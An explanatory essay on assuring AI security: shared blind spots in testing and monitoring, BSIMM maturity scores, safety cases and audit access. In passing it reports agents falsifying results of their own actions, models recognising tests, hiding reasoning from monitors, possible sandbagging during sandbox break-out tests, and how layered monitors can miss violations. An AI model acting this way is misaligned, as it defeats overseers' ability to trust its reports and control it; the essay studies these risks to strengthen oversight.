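John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. In a million random test cases, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than independence would predict. On two inputs, eight versions failed. The experiment compared programs with each other rather than tests with monitors, but people who check a system also tend to have trouble with the same hard parts of a problem.

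### Where shared blind spots come from

A company may let one team write both the tests and the monitoring rules. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most employees who do red teaming know little about linguistics, law, history or other cultures. If the same employees decide what triggers an alert, both the tests and the monitoring can miss an insult that only speakers of another language would recognise.

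Different teams may still work from the same threat model. If the wholesaler's threat model leaves out dishonest employees, nobody will test for them or set up alerts to detect them. Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when its analysts all agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. After the war, it set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. A company could likewise have someone write a second threat model without seeing the first.

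The same AI model may also judge both the test and live use. According to *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* by SentinelOne, which sells security products, all current cybersecurity benchmarks for language models use language models as graders, often from the same vendor as the model under test. "All" is too strong, since ExploitGym checks for a flag instead, but the concern is sound because a model that accepts a politely worded fraud when grading a test will probably also accept it when monitoring real conversations.

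Phil Venables, formerly head of information security at Google Cloud, told the Silver Bullet Security Podcast that having agents verify other agents' output could be very useful if there is "sufficient independence". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If OpenAI is right, independent verification will matter more.

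An extra layer can lower the detection rate if it only reviews what an earlier layer has flagged. In OpenAI's monitoring, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. Suppose the investigators review only what the classifiers escalate, and each stage catches 60% of the violations that reach it. Together they catch 36% of violations, while the classifiers alone would catch 60%. The second stage may still be worth having, because it can remove false alarms that would otherwise overwhelm the staff.

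A company can plant flaws to measure how often testing and monitoring miss the same ones. Suppose it plants 50, and each method misses 20. If the misses are independent, about eight flaws should escape both methods. If 15 do, the misses probably have a common cause, and the company should look for it before paying for more testing or monitoring.

### Errors pass between the activities too

The second premise holds only when results reach the people who need them. OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' behaviour in May and June, but the warnings didn't reach the people who could have acted on them.

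Teams can spread a mistake even when they communicate perfectly. The wholesaler's risk register omits the risk of dishonest employees, so the testers don't test for it and the monitoring team writes no alert for it. At the end of the year, the risk assessor finds no failed test and no incident, and leaves the register as it is. The records agree only because everyone worked from the same incomplete register. Reports from outside researchers and incidents at other companies can correct this kind of error because they don't depend on the register.

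The third premise is true of a well-run programme. An outsider can pick an incident from last year and ask for the test that followed, or pick a failed test and see whether the risk estimate changed. These checks are more useful than a company's assurance that it tests thoroughly. If the company can show neither a follow-up test nor a changed estimate, the activities are not working together, however good each one is.

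Records also have to be trustworthy. In some transcripts from the July incident, METR's investigators found that agents had falsified the results of their own actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends keeping agents' transcripts in storage where nobody can change them afterwards. That protects the recorded transcripts, but it doesn't help if nobody logged the relevant action.

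### The case for judging the process

Some specialists conclude that, because security is so hard to test, people should look at how an organisation works instead. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a nonprofit that researches machine learning security, makes this case in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026). It argues that benchmarks can't show whether a system is secure, because publishing a benchmark often contaminates it, most benchmarks measure narrow performance, and security is a property of the whole system. It adds that a model can perform well on security tasks without being secure. For example, GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench showed how well the model attacks a browser engine, but not how easily an outsider could manipulate it.

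*No Security Meter for AI* compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing and on buffer overflows, errors that let an attacker write data beyond its allotted memory. In 2026 most security people still talk about red teaming and prompt injection. Over about 30 years, software engineers moved from attacking finished programs to analysing their code and architecture, and then to assessing the whole development process. The institute behind the paper thinks a similar change will "probably" work for AI. For now it recommends cleaning up training data and using good assurance processes, but warns that even these won't provide a security meter. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, called the paper a good report.

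Other researchers share this distrust of benchmarks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), from an April workshop on security agents, identifies three basic classes of weakness in current benchmarks. It recommends treating benchmarks as sceptically as any other system with security claims.

The comparison with 1998 is weak in one respect, because a reviewer can find the faulty line by reading a program's code, but nobody can find a fault by reading a model's weights. The reviewer can still examine the data, prompts, permissions and surrounding software, where the refund shop and the wholesaler made most of their repairs.

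Gary McGraw, who co-founded the institute, made the same argument about ordinary software years ago. In *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, published in Dr. Dobb's, he wrote that penetration testing has limited power. A "badness-ometer" can show that software is bad, but a good reading doesn't show that it is secure. Dark Reading's *Expert* adds that nobody can measure security directly, because software's behaviour depends on its surroundings, such as the network and the firewall. But people can measure the process that produces the software and inspect the results of each stage.

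The best-known way of measuring that process is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which McGraw created with Sammy Migues and Brian Chess in 2008. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) explains that assessors check which of 128 security activities an organisation has adopted. The activities fall into 12 practices, and annual reports give the percentage of organisations that have adopted each activity. *The current state of security* (2024), a study of German software companies, lists the four areas that BSIMM covers:

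- governance, which includes organising and measuring the security effort
- intelligence, meaning shared knowledge such as security guidance and threat models
- development touchpoints, where staff analyse particular pieces of software
- deployment, which includes configuration, maintenance and network security

BSIMM has no separate version for AI. On the podcast, McGraw asked Venables whether enough organisations were securing AI effectively to provide data for one, and Venables thought the field was probably close to that point. In his experience, banks are ahead because they already had teams that validate mathematical models, but few other companies have anything as developed. An AI version based on today's practice might therefore mostly describe banks and technology companies, and fit an online shop poorly.

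### Whether a mature process produces a secure product

BSIMM is designed to describe what companies do rather than recommend practices, and an activity's popularity doesn't show that it works. BSIMM also records each activity only as adopted or not, so a red team that finds 95% of flaws is recorded the same way as one that finds 20%. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* uses five levels of adoption, which give more detail, but these don't measure effectiveness either.

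The Berryville Institute's objection to benchmarks also applies to process measures. Once customers ask for a score, companies have a reason to adopt whatever raises it. A company might hold a risk meeting every month, keep perfect minutes and never change a product as a result. An assessor who reads those minutes also learns only about the staff's work, while a tester can observe how the system behaves. If an AI assistant leaks a customer's address during a test, records of good management can't disprove the leak.

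Checking whether companies with higher maturity scores have fewer breaches could settle the dispute, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for BSIMM. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (2021), a systematic review of research on building security into fast software development, found that very few studies had validated security metrics with real data.

Such a comparison would need many companies. Suppose 5% of companies with low scores suffer a serious breach each year, and a good process halves that to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher would need to follow about 900 companies in each group for a year. BSIMM's recent reports have covered roughly 120 to 130 companies. With about 60 in each group, the study would take around 15 years, by which time the companies and their attackers would have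 changed.

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2023), Nusrat Zahan and colleagues compared the security practices of open-source software packages with the number of vulnerabilities that outsiders had reported in them. The practices predicted only 9% to 12% of the variation in those numbers, and packages with better overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. Popular packages probably have better practices and also attract more researchers, who find more flaws, so the result doesn't show that good practices cause vulnerabilities. An AI developer that makes reporting easy may also look worse because it receives more reports.

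The evidence doesn't justify treating a maturity score as a measure of security. Process evidence is more useful for interpreting tests. A customer can learn from good records how long the testers worked, which version they tested, whether they used the same grader as last time and what has changed since. The records also show what the company did after its last failure, which no test of the current system can reveal.

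### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A company that has test results, safeguards and a response plan still has to explain why together they are enough. One way is to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

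The author of a safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that hostile messages will not cost the shop more than it can afford. Three smaller claims could support it:

| Claim | Evidence | How a critic could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated hostile messages cost at most $4 a day | Two successes in 500 test messages, and a limit of $50 per refund | Real attackers may write better messages than the testers did |
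| A single attack costs at most $1,500 | Software stops automatic refunds once they reach that total for the day | The total resets at midnight |
| The supervisor stops an attack within an hour of the alert | A drill on a Sunday night | The monitor may recognise too few messages to raise the alert |

The attack on the second claim succeeds because the limit resets at midnight. Someone who starts at 11 p.m. could take up to $1,500 before midnight and another $1,500 soon after. The shop can fix this by applying the limit to any 24-hour period instead of each calendar day. Test reports, software settings and response plans are usually kept in separate documents. Each document was accurate, so nobody would have noticed the problem by reading them separately.

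A written argument also shows which evidence matters most. With the corrected limit, the second claim depends entirely on the refund software, so the shop should check that software first. The claim would still hold if testing showed that the agent was easy to manipulate.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, would require structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of ability.

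The Indian Express gives the main technical proposals, which combine evidence from all four activities:

- Developers clean up training data and make graders penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, so that training doesn't reward cheating.
- They track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- They attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model saved during training.
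- A live monitor alerts someone on call and automatically pauses the run if it detects serious misbehaviour.

OpenAI also wants to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. A grader that penalised suspicious reasoning during training could teach the model to omit that reasoning while still misbehaving, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then miss the misbehaviour.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extended the approach. OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet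 access, and teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the sandbox. This tests the sandbox against attackers of about the right ability, but if those models deliberately held back, OpenAI would overestimate its defences.

### Criticism of safety cases

A safety case needs a defined context, and general-purpose AI often lacks one. Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) argues that the risks of general models have been difficult to assess accurately because the models have so many possible uses and no clear operating boundaries. It adds that suitable techniques already exist and need adapting to AI. An aircraft maker can specify the speeds, loads and weather that its safety case covers, but the developer of a language model can't list what customers will do with it. The refund shop is therefore better placed to write a safety case for its agent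 than the developer is to write one for the model.

Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead.

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work, and that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open. In his view, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

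He thought a good safety case would have saved the aircraft, so his findings count more against bad safety cases than against the method. But they also show that a company can produce a long document in the right format and still miss the hazard that matters. OpenAI's review arrangements don't rule this out. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but both belong to the organisation that wants to train and release the model.

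### What outside auditors can add

Outside auditors don't share the developer's deadlines, and they may use a different threat model. They can also correct a company's account of its own failures, as METR's investigators did when they examined the agents' motive for the July attack.

The access that auditors need depends on what they have to find out.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Do the safeguards stop a skilled attacker? | The finished product, several accounts and permission to make prohibited requests |
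| What can the model do without safeguards? | A version that doesn't refuse, with tools and plenty of computing power |
| Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | The model's internal activations |
| Do the company's records match what happened? | Raw logs that the auditor selects, and interviews with staff |
| Can the company stop a failure in time? | The history of past alerts, and a drill that staff don't expect |

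An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers can investigate the first question and little else. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need to examine a model's internal workings and documents about its development. Developers reasonably worry about leaks of weights and trade secrets, but they can reduce that risk by letting auditors work on the developer's premises, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI. The terms of access can still limit an audit. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the safeguards and the company's response, so the investigators couldn't assess the decision to let the June run continue.

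Access will matter even more if developers have to prove that their safeguards are adequate. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that they do so before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI would partly measure progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It has published its models' scores, but they come from internal code, and third parties can't verify them. An auditor would need to run that code, or an equivalent, on text that the developer hadn't chosen. Even then, the scores would be hard to compare between laboratories and wouldn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts.

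Smaller companies are more likely to get a standard audit. Venables mentions AIUC-1, a specification he and others have worked on with the AI Underwriting Company. Audit firms can use it within SOC 2, an established audit for companies that handle customers' data. A common specification makes audits cheaper and easier to compare. But if every firm checks the same list of controls, a second audit will probably miss whatever the first one missed.
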